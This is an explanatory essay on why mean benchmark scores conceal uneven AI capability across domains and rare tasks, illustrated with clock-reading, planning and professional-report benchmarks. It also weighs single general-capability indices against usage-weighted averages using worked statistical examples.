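# Average benchmark scores and the long tail of AI capability: what one number hides, and how to summarise performance that differs from task to task

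## How an average score hides failures

Developers and independent testers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Testers often group related questions or tasks into domains, such as contest mathematics or reading images. They usually publish an aggregate score, a single number computed from the results on many questions, tasks or benchmarks, most often their arithmetic mean. An aggregate score makes models easy to rank, but it hides how much a model's performance varies between domains, since the same model can excel in one and fail in another.

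Clock reading is the usual example of a failure that an average score can hide. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, compares that result with scores on ClockBench, a benchmark of 720 questions about 180 clock faces. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench read the clocks correctly 50.6% of the time (the chapter's list of highlights has 50.1%), compared with about 90% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three.

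The medal and the clock score belong to different models. GPT-5.4 set the clock score, although VentureBeat credited both results to Gemini Deep Think. Performance is also uneven within single models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best entry on the clock chart, read only 32.2% of clocks correctly, yet it scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables. That was within half a point of the best human expert. Claude Opus 4.6 read only 8.9% of clocks correctly in the same month that it led the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

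Models have since improved at reading clocks. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported that the best model scored 13.3% when Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, and that a year later GPT-5.6 Sol Max scored 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. The gap is wider on another test of everyday vision, Humanity's Sixth Sense, which has 522 questions about images and video clips that people answer by intuition, such as whether a car will fit between parked ones. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, GPT-6 Astra led 25 models with 53.6%, and people scored 93.1%.

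Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they usually judge it against the pattern of human performance. People also find some tasks harder than others, but most find the clocks easy, which is why failing at them is odd. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. VentureBeat credits co-author Ethan Mollick with coining it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularised "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* uses "jagged frontier" in its overview and "jagged intelligence" in its chapter on technical performance.

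### Two models with the same average

In a hypothetical example, two models take a test with five equally weighted domains.

| Domain | Task weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1/5 | 95 | 80 |
| Coding | 1/5 | 95 | 80 |
| Science | 1/5 | 95 | 80 |
| Law | 1/5 | 95 | 80 |
| Reading images | 1/5 | 20 | 80 |
| **Mean** | | **80** | **80** |

The column of scores under each model, before anyone combines them, is its capability profile. The task weights are the share that each domain has in the aggregate score. If *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the weights, which add up to 1, and *x*₁ to *x*₅ are a model's scores, then the aggregate score is

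*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅.

Model A's average is (95 + 95 + 95 + 95 + 20) / 5 = 400 / 5 = 80, and Model B's is also 80 because it scores 80 on every task.

If you pick one of the five domains at random, then a question from it, each model has an 80% chance of answering correctly, as its average suggests. But hardly anybody uses a model that way. A person who needs photographs of meters and dials transcribed would get a right answer from Model A one time in five, and from Model B four times in five. A lawyer who never uploads an image would do better with Model A, by 15 points. Model A doesn't score near 80 in any domain, so its average doesn't describe how well it works for a user with a single kind of task.

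An average can hide failures like these in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is dilution, where the sample includes the failures but a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell where they are. The second is omission, where nobody sampled the tasks on which the failures would occur.

### Dilution

A failure in one domain lowers the mean in proportion to that domain's weight. If a model's score in a domain drops from 95 to 20, the mean falls by 75 times the weight. With five equally weighted domains that is 15 points, which most readers would notice. With fifty it is 1.5 points, about the gap between neighbouring models on many leaderboards. Total failure in one of *n* equally weighted domains lowers the mean by at most 100/*n* points, so a model with a mean of 95 over twenty domains may have scored zero in one and 100 in the rest. Adding domains to the test makes such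 failures harder to see, because each new domain reduces the weight of the others.

Real results can closely resemble the invented table. PlanBench tests whether a model can write a full plan from a structured description of a problem, such as stacking blocks in a given order or carrying packages between places. Stanford HAI charts results from Corrêa and colleagues, who compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches systematically through possible states. Both attempted 45 tasks in each of eight domains.

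| PlanBench domain | LAMA, tasks solved | GPT-5, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **205** |

The two planners' totals are 56.7% and 56.9%, a difference of one task. These similar averages hide large differences on individual domains. GPT-5 solved every Spanner problem, while LAMA solved a third of them, and LAMA solved more than twice as many Rovers problems as GPT-5. They tied only on Floortile, where both did badly.

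A model can also have the highest average score without being the best in every domain. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models interpret scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 64% but leads in only three of the eight domains. A laboratory that works mainly in one of the other five could have reason to choose a different model, but couldn't tell this from the average score.

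Partial credit can make a failure even harder to see in an average. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how the same company tested nine models as drivers of a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a mean of 71.0 out of 100. It earned full marks for moving around a warehouse and aced three more tasks, including playing a toy piano. If all four count as 100, the other six must average about 52. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. Because an unfinished task can still earn points, Astra's mean of 71 is higher than the share of attempts it completed (61 of 100).

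A domain score is also an average, so it can hide failures in the same way. Results can differ widely even in a domain that sounds as narrow as clock reading. GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a Chinese study's dashboard tasks, which included clocks and gauges, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, but 5% on an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. The time on the clock may matter as well. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock-reading network to check whether an image generator drew clocks at the requested time. In drawing styles new to the generator, they judged 71.6%, 62.8% and 79.4% of the quarter-hour drawings correct, respectively. At other times, the specialised network's figure hardly changed, at 77.6%, while GPT-5.6's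 fell to 50.7% and Claude Opus 5's to 46.7%. The most likely explanation is that the two general models misread these other times, but this is an inference because the paper gives no human readings for those clocks.

Dilution is easy to fix, at least in principle. The testers have the results for every question and can publish them by domain or by finer categories.

### Omission

A table of results can't show failures on tasks that nobody tested. This matters because a large share of use comes from the long tail, the many kinds of task that are each rare.

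Suppose that one type of task makes up 1 in 10,000 of the requests that people send to a model, and that testers build a benchmark of 1,000 questions by drawing at random from those requests. This is about as fair a test as anyone could design, since each type appears in proportion to its use. The chance that a given question is not of this type is 0.9999, and the chance that none of the 1,000 questions is of this type is

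0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905.

So there is about a 90% chance that the test doesn't include the type at all. The testers would need around 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Missing one task type that makes up 1 in 10,000 uses matters little, but 3,000 such types together make up 3,000 × 0.0001 = 30% of use. A 1,000-question test will then contain about 300 questions from the tail. On average, some 2,715 of the 3,000 types will not appear, about 270 will appear once, and only about 14 will appear twice or more. One question is too few to estimate a success rate. Even a rough estimate, based on some 30 questions for each rare type, would require a benchmark of 300,000 questions.

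The test's mean is still an unbiased estimate of the overall success rate, because the rare types sampled by chance represent those left out. It is also fairly precise. For a model that answers 80% of requests correctly, the standard error with 1,000 questions is about 1.3 percentage points. But the testers don't learn how well the model does on individual types. One model might succeed on 95% of the common requests and 45% of the rare ones, for an overall rate of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. Another might succeed on 80% of both. The two would look alike on this test, just as Model A and Model B did on theirs.

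If the testers had labelled the rare questions, they could recover part of the picture. Three hundred questions are enough to tell 45% from 80% for the tail as a whole. They are not enough to find out what 45% consists of. Perhaps the model gets each rare type right a bit less than half the time, or perhaps it handles 45% of the types perfectly and always fails on the others. With one question for each type these two situations produce the same results, though they mean very different things to the person whose job consists of one rare task. (Whether models do in fact fail more often on rare tasks is a matter for experiments, and the arithmetic cannot settle it.)

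In the PlanBench tests, the researchers also ran the problems with scrambled descriptions that disguised their structure. LAMA, whose search does not depend on what things are called, solved 204 tasks with either wording. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152 overall, and from 15 to 7 on Sokoban. If the researchers had used only the ordinary wording, they would have reported a near tie and had no reason to doubt it. People do not normally ask for plans in scrambled terms, so the 152 is not a good forecast of performance in use, but the drop shows how much a result can depend on a variant that a test leaves out.

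### When the sample leans towards some domains

The analysis so far assumes that testers draw questions in proportion to use. They rarely do, and then the mean itself is wrong. If untested tasks make up a share *u* of use, the test overstates a model's average by *u* times its score on tested tasks minus its score on untested ones, or *u* × (tested − untested). If the invented test left out image reading, Model A would average 95 and Model B would still average 80. If images are a fifth of use, the test would overstate Model A's average by 0.2 × (95 − 20) = 15 points. Adding more questions from the other four domains would not reduce this error, but it would make people more confident in the wrong number.

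Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that testers can grade. Stanford HAI notes that the benchmarks in its main comparison with human performance cover tasks "that can be structurally evaluated", and that physical tasks "resist repeatable scoring" because surroundings and hardware vary and many approaches are valid. The same chapter reports a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, where robots manipulate objects in software, and 12% on real household tasks. The two figures come from different tasks and different systems, so the gap is only suggestive, but a reader who saw only the simulated figure would greatly overestimate how well robots perform at home.

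An average score can also hide failures on tasks that benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes that most benchmarking so far has covered fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports. It also raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) concentrate their limited resources on a few central domains, such as coding, and neglect a long tail of economically valuable ones. If so, performance in untested domains will fall further behind the published score, because developers improve what testers measure.

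Illingworth argues that the gap in clock reading narrowed once ClockBench had made the task a benchmark. The dates fit, but models improved at many things that year, so the dates alone can't show whether the benchmark or general progress was the cause. An experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025), which Stanford HAI summarises, is more direct. After they fine-tuned models on 5,000 synthetic clock images, the models read familiar styles of clock better, but the gain did not carry over to real photographs or to clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. A test using only familiar clocks would have shown the improvement and missed these failures.

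A benchmark average can also understate how well a model handles ordinary requests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions designed to be difficult for AI, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 38.3%. That score is not an estimate of the share of ordinary requests a model gets right. Unless we know how a benchmark's tasks relate to the tasks people bring to a model, we can't tell whether to adjust the mean up or down.

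Most researchers who work on evaluation would accept that an average score can hide failures. They disagree about how much this matters and what testers should report in place of the mean, or beside it. Some argue that scores in different domains rise together, so one general number loses little information. Others would weight tasks by use, let the weakest domains limit the score, or publish all the separate scores with a measure of their spread. Others hold that no way of combining task scores is neutral.

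## The view that one general score is enough

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the case for a single number rests on this. If a model's coding score already gives a good idea of its mathematics score, publishing both adds little, and one general score could stand in for most of a long table. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, scores correlate highly even between domains that seem to have little in common. (Researchers dispute the reason, but the argument needs only the correlation.)

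A plain average makes poor use of this correlation, because models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. A model that averages 90 on easy benchmarks may be weaker than one that averages 40 on hard ones. Old benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart, so models released years apart may have no useful benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses both problems by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together.

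### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model *m* has one number, its capability *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* has two, a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point, and it is steeper when the questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

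WinoGrande, a test from 2019 in which a model picks the word that fits a gap in a sentence, serves as the fixed point of the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of the original GPT-4 at 1.60. Its predicted score on WinoGrande is therefore

σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / 1.202 ≈ 83%.

For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, with a capability of 2.65, the same calculation gives 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-5's predicted score is σ(4 × 0.15) ≈ 65% and GPT-4's is σ(4 × −0.90) ≈ 3%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the first benchmark and 62 on the second, so a gap in raw points means little unless we know which benchmark it comes from.

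Models that took different tests can be placed on one scale if some models took more than one of the tests. Suppose Model P took WinoGrande and a newer test, while Model Q took only the newer one. P scored 80% on WinoGrande, so its capability is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. If P scored 50% on the newer test, that test's difficulty is also 1.39. If Q scored 73% on the newer test, its capability is 1.39 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / *α* = 1.39 + 0.99 / *α*, where *α* is that test's slope. This comes to 2.38 if the slope is 1 and 1.88 if it is 2. To find the slope, we need at least one more model that took both tests.

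A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these provide too few links. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scale needs a fixed point because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The published index applies the same method to newer data and converts the results to different units.

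### How well one number fits

On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation between models on average (an R² of 0.71). On those with more than 40 scores, it explained 81%. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, an R² of 0.71 leaves a typical error of about 11 points, and an R² of 0.81 leaves about 9.

Ho and colleagues also held back a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with an R² of 0.86 and a typical error (root mean square) of about 10 points. The R² is higher here partly because it pools all the benchmarks, so it also reflects correct predictions that models score lower on hard tests than on easy ones. For choosing between models, the figures for single benchmarks are more relevant.

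A better argument for the general score is that it predicts results it wasn't built from. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing it. The estimated capabilities predicted the logarithm of these horizons with an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this comparison doesn't test how well the general score predicts performance in the long tail.

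Ho and colleagues also tested whether the correlation comes from developers optimising for the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that the big developers report and from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. That difference is small compared with the 0.55 units that the best models gain in a year, and random splits of the benchmarks could plausibly produce one as large.

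The formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. They chose a single number for simplicity, but they write that "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number". They also warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence on the result, although the questions would be the same.

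### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If scores are so closely related, testers may not need to run most of the tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores were available for only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs, or 23.3%. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them from the others and measured the errors.

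Their method, BenchPress, comes from the kind of system that guesses how a viewer will rate a film. It first converts each percentage *s* to ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), which reverses the logistic curve and spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the prediction for a model on a benchmark comes down to

*x* = *a* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

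Here *a* is the model's average standing on its known tests, *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe the model's leanings, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ describe how much those leanings help on the benchmark. The program picks the *u* and *v* values that best fit the known scores. In an invented example, a model has *a* = 1.0, *u*₁ = 0.5 and *u*₂ = −0.4, and a benchmark has *v*₁ = 0.2 and *v*₂ = 1.0. The correction is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.3, so *x* = 0.7. If the average on that benchmark is 50% and one standard deviation equals one unit on the converted scale, the predicted score is 67%, compared with 73% from the model's average standing alone.

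Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of dimensions with a simpler method and found that two gave the smallest errors on hidden scores. A second dimension can capture some specialisation that a single one misses. With more than two, the errors rose, most likely because three-quarters of the table is empty and, with so little data, the extra dimensions start fitting noise.

The first dimension looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and it ranks the models much as their average standardised score does (a correlation of 0.89), which supports using the average. The second dimension separates coding and long documents from web search and contest mathematics. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, the two dimensions accounted for more than 90% of the variation. But these blocks are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks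 and only six models, and the differences among six models can span at most five dimensions.

The errors depend on which scores are already known.

| Scores known for the model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| A random half of its scores | 4.6 |
| Up to five benchmarks, chosen for accuracy | 3.93 |
| Up to five benchmarks, chosen from a low-cost list | 4.55 |
| One score, for a newly released model | 9.20 |
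| Five scores, for a newly released model | 4.83 |
| Ten scores, for a newly released model | 2.57 |

For the newly released models, BenchPress learned only from models that came out earlier, which is the fairest imitation of real use. But every row except the first counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a new model has 21 published scores and ten of them are known, ten of its 21 errors are zero from the start, so the median is the smallest of the eleven real errors. The 4.6 in the first row is a better guide, and it's a good result for data this messy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

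BenchPress also preserves most rankings. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. Across all untied pairs, the figure was 83.8%.

Half the errors are larger than the median of 4.6. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few large errors would dominate the mean. Some models were about 40 times harder to predict than others. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely, where few models had results, or where no other benchmark tracked the scores closely. They also tended to be larger for models with few known scores or no closely matching model in the table.

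Those conditions are typical of the long tail, and the table leaves out much of it. The researchers started with 316 benchmarks, merged near-duplicates, and then kept only benchmarks with results from at least eight models, and models with at least 15 scores. This left 133 benchmarks, so the accuracy figures describe the better-covered part of what people test, which is only part of what people do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, and they don't claim that the other tests are unnecessary.

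### Rankings across four professions

Exam-style benchmarks may correlate because they resemble one another, so it is useful to test professional work too. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote tasks that they might give a junior colleague, each calling for a report of several pages. They listed about 15 to 60 criteria for each task, and an AI judge checked each report against them. A model's score is the share of criteria it met, weighted by importance.

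The results cover 28 models and model settings. A rank correlation of 1 means that they rank in exactly the same order in a domain as on the comparison score, and 0 means no relation. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores.

| Domain | Correlation with the overall score | Correlation with the mean of the other three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Chemistry | 0.89 | 0.80 |
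| Finance | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Consulting | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The correlations in the first column are inflated, because each domain makes up a quarter of the overall score and so is partly correlated with itself. The second column removes that overlap, and the correlations are still high. This is partly because the models vary so widely, from Claude 3.5 Haiku at 27.6 overall to GPT-5 at 65.9. Almost any test would put those two in the right order. People usually choose between models with much closer scores, and the general score is less helpful for that.

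Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (without its thinking mode) are a real pair of this kind.

| Domain | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 33.6 | 45.8 |
| Chemistry | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| Finance | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Consulting | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| **Overall** | **53.4** | **53.5** |

Grok 4 ranks fourth of the 28 models in chemistry and 23rd in physics. In physics it scores 12 points below DeepSeek-V3.1, a gap that is unlikely to be chance because each model's physics score had a standard deviation of only two or three points over 16 runs. A physicist and a chemist should choose different models, but they couldn't tell that from the overall scores.

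The gap between groups of models also varies by subject. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 led the best open-weight models by less than a point in physics but by 15 points in finance.

### Ranking models and predicting failures

A high rank correlation reflects the order of the models, not how well any of them performs. In physics, the best of the 28 models scored only 50.8, and the rank correlations would be the same if all 28 had scored 40 points lower. We need to know more than a model's rank to predict whether it will fail at a task.

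Failures common to all models, as clock reading long was, don't contradict the view that one score is enough. In Epoch's formula, a test that is easy for people but hard for models has a high difficulty, so a model's capability score predicts its low result. But that difficulty can only be estimated from models' results on the test. Nobody has tested most tasks in the long tail, so they have no difficulty or slope to put into the formula, and even a perfectly accurate capability score can't predict how a model will do on them.

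Other failures belong to one model. Model A in the earlier example scores 95 in four domains and 20 in reading images, while Model B scores 80 in all five. Suppose the five tests have the same difficulty *D* and a slope of 1. Model B's capability is then *D* + ln(0.80 / 0.20) = *D* + 1.39. For Model A, the program looks for the single predicted score *p* that makes

4 × (95 − *p*)² + (20 − *p*)²

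as small as possible. The answer is the mean, 80, so Model A gets the same capability as Model B (ignoring the mild penalty on extreme values). The formula predicts 80% on image reading for both. It is right about Model B and 60 points too high for Model A.

The general score could still rank Model A correctly most of the time. If a Model C scored 60 in every domain, the general score would put A above C, which is right in four domains out of five. If there were fifty domains and Model A failed in only one, the ranking would be right in 98% of them, better than the 92.1% that BenchPress achieved. If Model C scored 10 on images instead of 60, the ranking would be right in every domain, but Model A would still misread four images out of five.

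A defender of the general score could reply that real models seldom look like Model A. Most of the errors that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found were small, which partly supports this. But the reply is about benchmark scores, which are also averages and can hide failures. Ho and colleagues used these averages because results for single questions are often unavailable. Even a correct prediction that a model will score 90% on a benchmark doesn't identify which tenth of the questions it will get wrong.

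The general score is most useful to people who don't yet know what they will use a model for, or who want to follow progress over several years. The person who needs to transcribe meters and dials is better off with a small test of their own. In a test of twenty photographs, Model A would get about 4 right and Model B about 16. The chance that Model A gets at least half of them right is about 0.3%.

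## The view that scores should be weighted by use

A small test of one's own works well for a person with one kind of task, but most people use a model for a mixture of tasks. An average can describe performance on a mixture well if it has the right weights. On this view, the problem with a published mean is its task weights. Testers often weight every domain equally, but few people divide their work that way. Testers should therefore publish scores by domain, so that each user can calculate an average weighted by their own mix of tasks.

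In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) applies this view to organisations that choose AI systems by their public benchmark scores. Each organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. According to Gans, the resulting error is predictable, since a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. An organisation may therefore gain from auditing its own mix of tasks before it commits to a system. The audit can also direct spending towards specific fixes whose value the benchmark doesn't show.

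### The gap between the two means

Suppose a benchmark has *n* equally weighted domains. A model scores *x*ᵢ in domain *i*, and its benchmark mean is *M*. A user brings a share *w*ᵢ of their tasks from that domain, and the shares add up to 1. With Σ standing for the sum over all domains,

user's mean − *M* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − Σ (1/*n*)*x*ᵢ = Σ (*w*ᵢ − 1/*n*)*x*ᵢ.

The differences *w*ᵢ − 1/*n* add up to zero, so subtracting the constant *M* from every score leaves the sum unchanged:

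user's mean − *M* = Σ (*w*ᵢ − 1/*n*)(*x*ᵢ − *M*) = *n* × Cov(*w*, *x*).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *x*), is the average of these products. It is negative when the user's heavier weights tend to fall on the model's lower scores.

Model A from the earlier example scores 95 in four domains and 20 in reading images. For a user whose tasks are 40% reading images and 15% each of the other four domains, the calculation is as follows.

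| Domain | Weight | Weight − 0.20 | Score | Score − 80 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four | 0.15 | −0.05 | 95 | +15 | −0.75 |
| Reading images | 0.40 | +0.20 | 20 | −60 | −12 |

The products add up to 4 × (−0.75) − 12 = −15, so the covariance is −3 and Model A's mean for this user is 80 − 15 = 65. Model B scores 80 on every task, so its mean is 80 for every user. The two models tie when images make up a fifth of use, and each further ten percentage points of images lowers Model A's mean by 7.5 points.

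The gap is also the product of the correlation between weights and scores, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and the standard deviation of the scores. Here that is −1 × 0.5 × 30 = −15. If the same user chose a model whose domain scores had a standard deviation of 5, the gap could not exceed 2.5 points. Reweighting therefore matters most for users who concentrate on a few domains and models whose scores vary widely across domains.

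Weighting by use can matter for real models with nearly the same overall score. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored nearly the same on ProfBench, the test of professional reports, but a physicist and a chemist can each use the published domain scores to calculate an average weighted by their own use.

| Mixture of tasks | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter from each of the four domains | 53.4 | 53.5 |
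| 70% physics, 10% from each other domain | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| 70% chemistry, 10% from each other domain | 58.7 | 54.9 |

### Known points on a line of tasks

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the covariance between use and score will usually work against the user, though in principle it could favour the user as often as not.

His model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a number as its correct answer, and this number drifts at random along the line (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI system knows the answers at scattered points. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off a value. If the task is a distance *a* from one point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is

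*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The error in the middle of a gap of length 8 is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, compared with 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2. The average error over a whole gap is a sixth of its length, or 1.33 for the long gap and 0.33 for the short one. The long gap also contains four times as many tasks.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A walker spends 20% of the journey on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

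0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If the walker can accept an average of up to 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it isn't. A place picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, which statisticians call the inspection paradox.

This calculation applies the covariance identity to lengths instead of scores. The walker's weights differ from one half by −0.3 and +0.3, and the spans differ from their mean of 5 metres by −3 and +3. Multiplying each weight difference by the matching span difference and adding the products gives 1.8, the difference between 5 and 6.8. More generally, the average length of the gap that a random task falls in is the ordinary average gap length multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, this is 5 × (1 + 0.6²)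 = 6.8.

When known points fall at random with an average density of *λ* per unit of length, the mean gap is 1/*λ* and the CV is 1. A random task then falls in a gap of average length 2/*λ*, and its expected error is 1/(3*λ*), twice what we would get by counting every gap equally.

### When to rely on the system

In Gans's model, using the system on a task is worth 1 − error/*q*, and doing without it is worth 0. The number *q* is the user's tolerance for error. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and low when they are costly. A user who can't tell good tasks from bad ones has to decide on the average, and should adopt the system only if

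*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*).

With two known points per unit of length, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. A firm with a tolerance of 0.1 should decline the system, because each use would be worth 1 − 0.167/0.1 = −0.67 on average. A benchmark that counted gaps equally would give an error of 0.083 and a value of +0.17. Managers who relied on that benchmark would buy the system, and their staff would find it worse than useless. Gans offers this as one explanation of why staff lose trust in systems that looked good when their employer chose them.

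More training may not remove the unevenness. If builders double the number of pylons by halving every span, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, the engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's falls to 3.4. Both averages halve, but their ratio is still 1.36, and the walker still spends 80% of the journey on the longer spans. In the version with randomly scattered points, greater density also lowers the average error but leaves the CV at 1. This may help explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise.

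Users can still benefit when relative unevenness stays constant. Suppose a user tolerates an error of up to 1, which corresponds to the walker's limit of 6 metres. On the original bridge, the error in the middle of a long span is 2. On the denser bridge, the largest error anywhere is 1, so this user no longer has any reason to avoid the long spans.

Developers can also make coverage more even by choosing where to add knowledge. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cuts the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts that average only to 6.6 metres. The engineer's average falls to 3.33 metres in both cases, so a developer who cared only about that figure would have no reason to split the longer span first.

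Users who know where a system is reliable can avoid many errors without any change to the system. With a tolerance of 1, relying on the original bridge everywhere is worth 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13 per task. Relying on it only for short spans is worth 0.67 on a fifth of tasks, or 0.13 per task overall. Someone who also knew that the first 1.17 metres at each end of a long span were safe could raise that to 0.24. Under Gans's formulas for randomly scattered points, indiscriminate use at the adoption threshold is worth 0 and fully informed use is worth about 0.34, where an error-free answer is worth 1.

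These are upper limits, because they assume the user knows the expected error on every task. Real users learn it by trying the system and checking the results. Gans shows that this can be quick for a narrow, repetitive workflow but slow for open-ended work, where users learn little about one task from doing another.

### Whether benchmarks make this mistake

The bridge result depends on the engineer counting each span once. If testers drew questions at random from real use, eight out of ten would fall on a long span, and the test would give 6.8 metres, the same figure the walker experiences. Gans recommends this kind of sampling as one remedy. His factor of two therefore applies only to benchmarks that give every gap the same weight, and nobody can check whether a benchmark does this, because the gaps in a real model can't be seen. People chose domains such as law and chemistry for reasons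 other than matching those gaps.

The model also assumes that users' tasks are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, regardless of where the known points are. This is doubtful, because developers have good reason to improve performance on the tasks people bring most often, and those tasks are probably better represented in training data. If builders had put the closely spaced pylons where most people walked, and 80% of steps fell on short spans, the walkers' average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, so the engineer's figure of 5 would be too pessimistic.

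The covariance identity is more useful here than the bridge because it holds whether the error is positive or negative. Users have to work out the sign of the covariance from their own weights and the model's scores. They can't infer it from the inspection paradox.

### Use changes with the model

Weights based on past use depend on how good the model was at the time. Suppose the user whose work is 40% images stops using Model A for them and reads them by eye. The log of requests then contains only the other four domains, and the usage-weighted score rises from 65 to 95, although the model is no help with 40% of the work. Gans recommends reporting two figures in such cases, the model's value where people use it and the share of tasks they use it for. Model A's result would then be 95 on 60% of the work.

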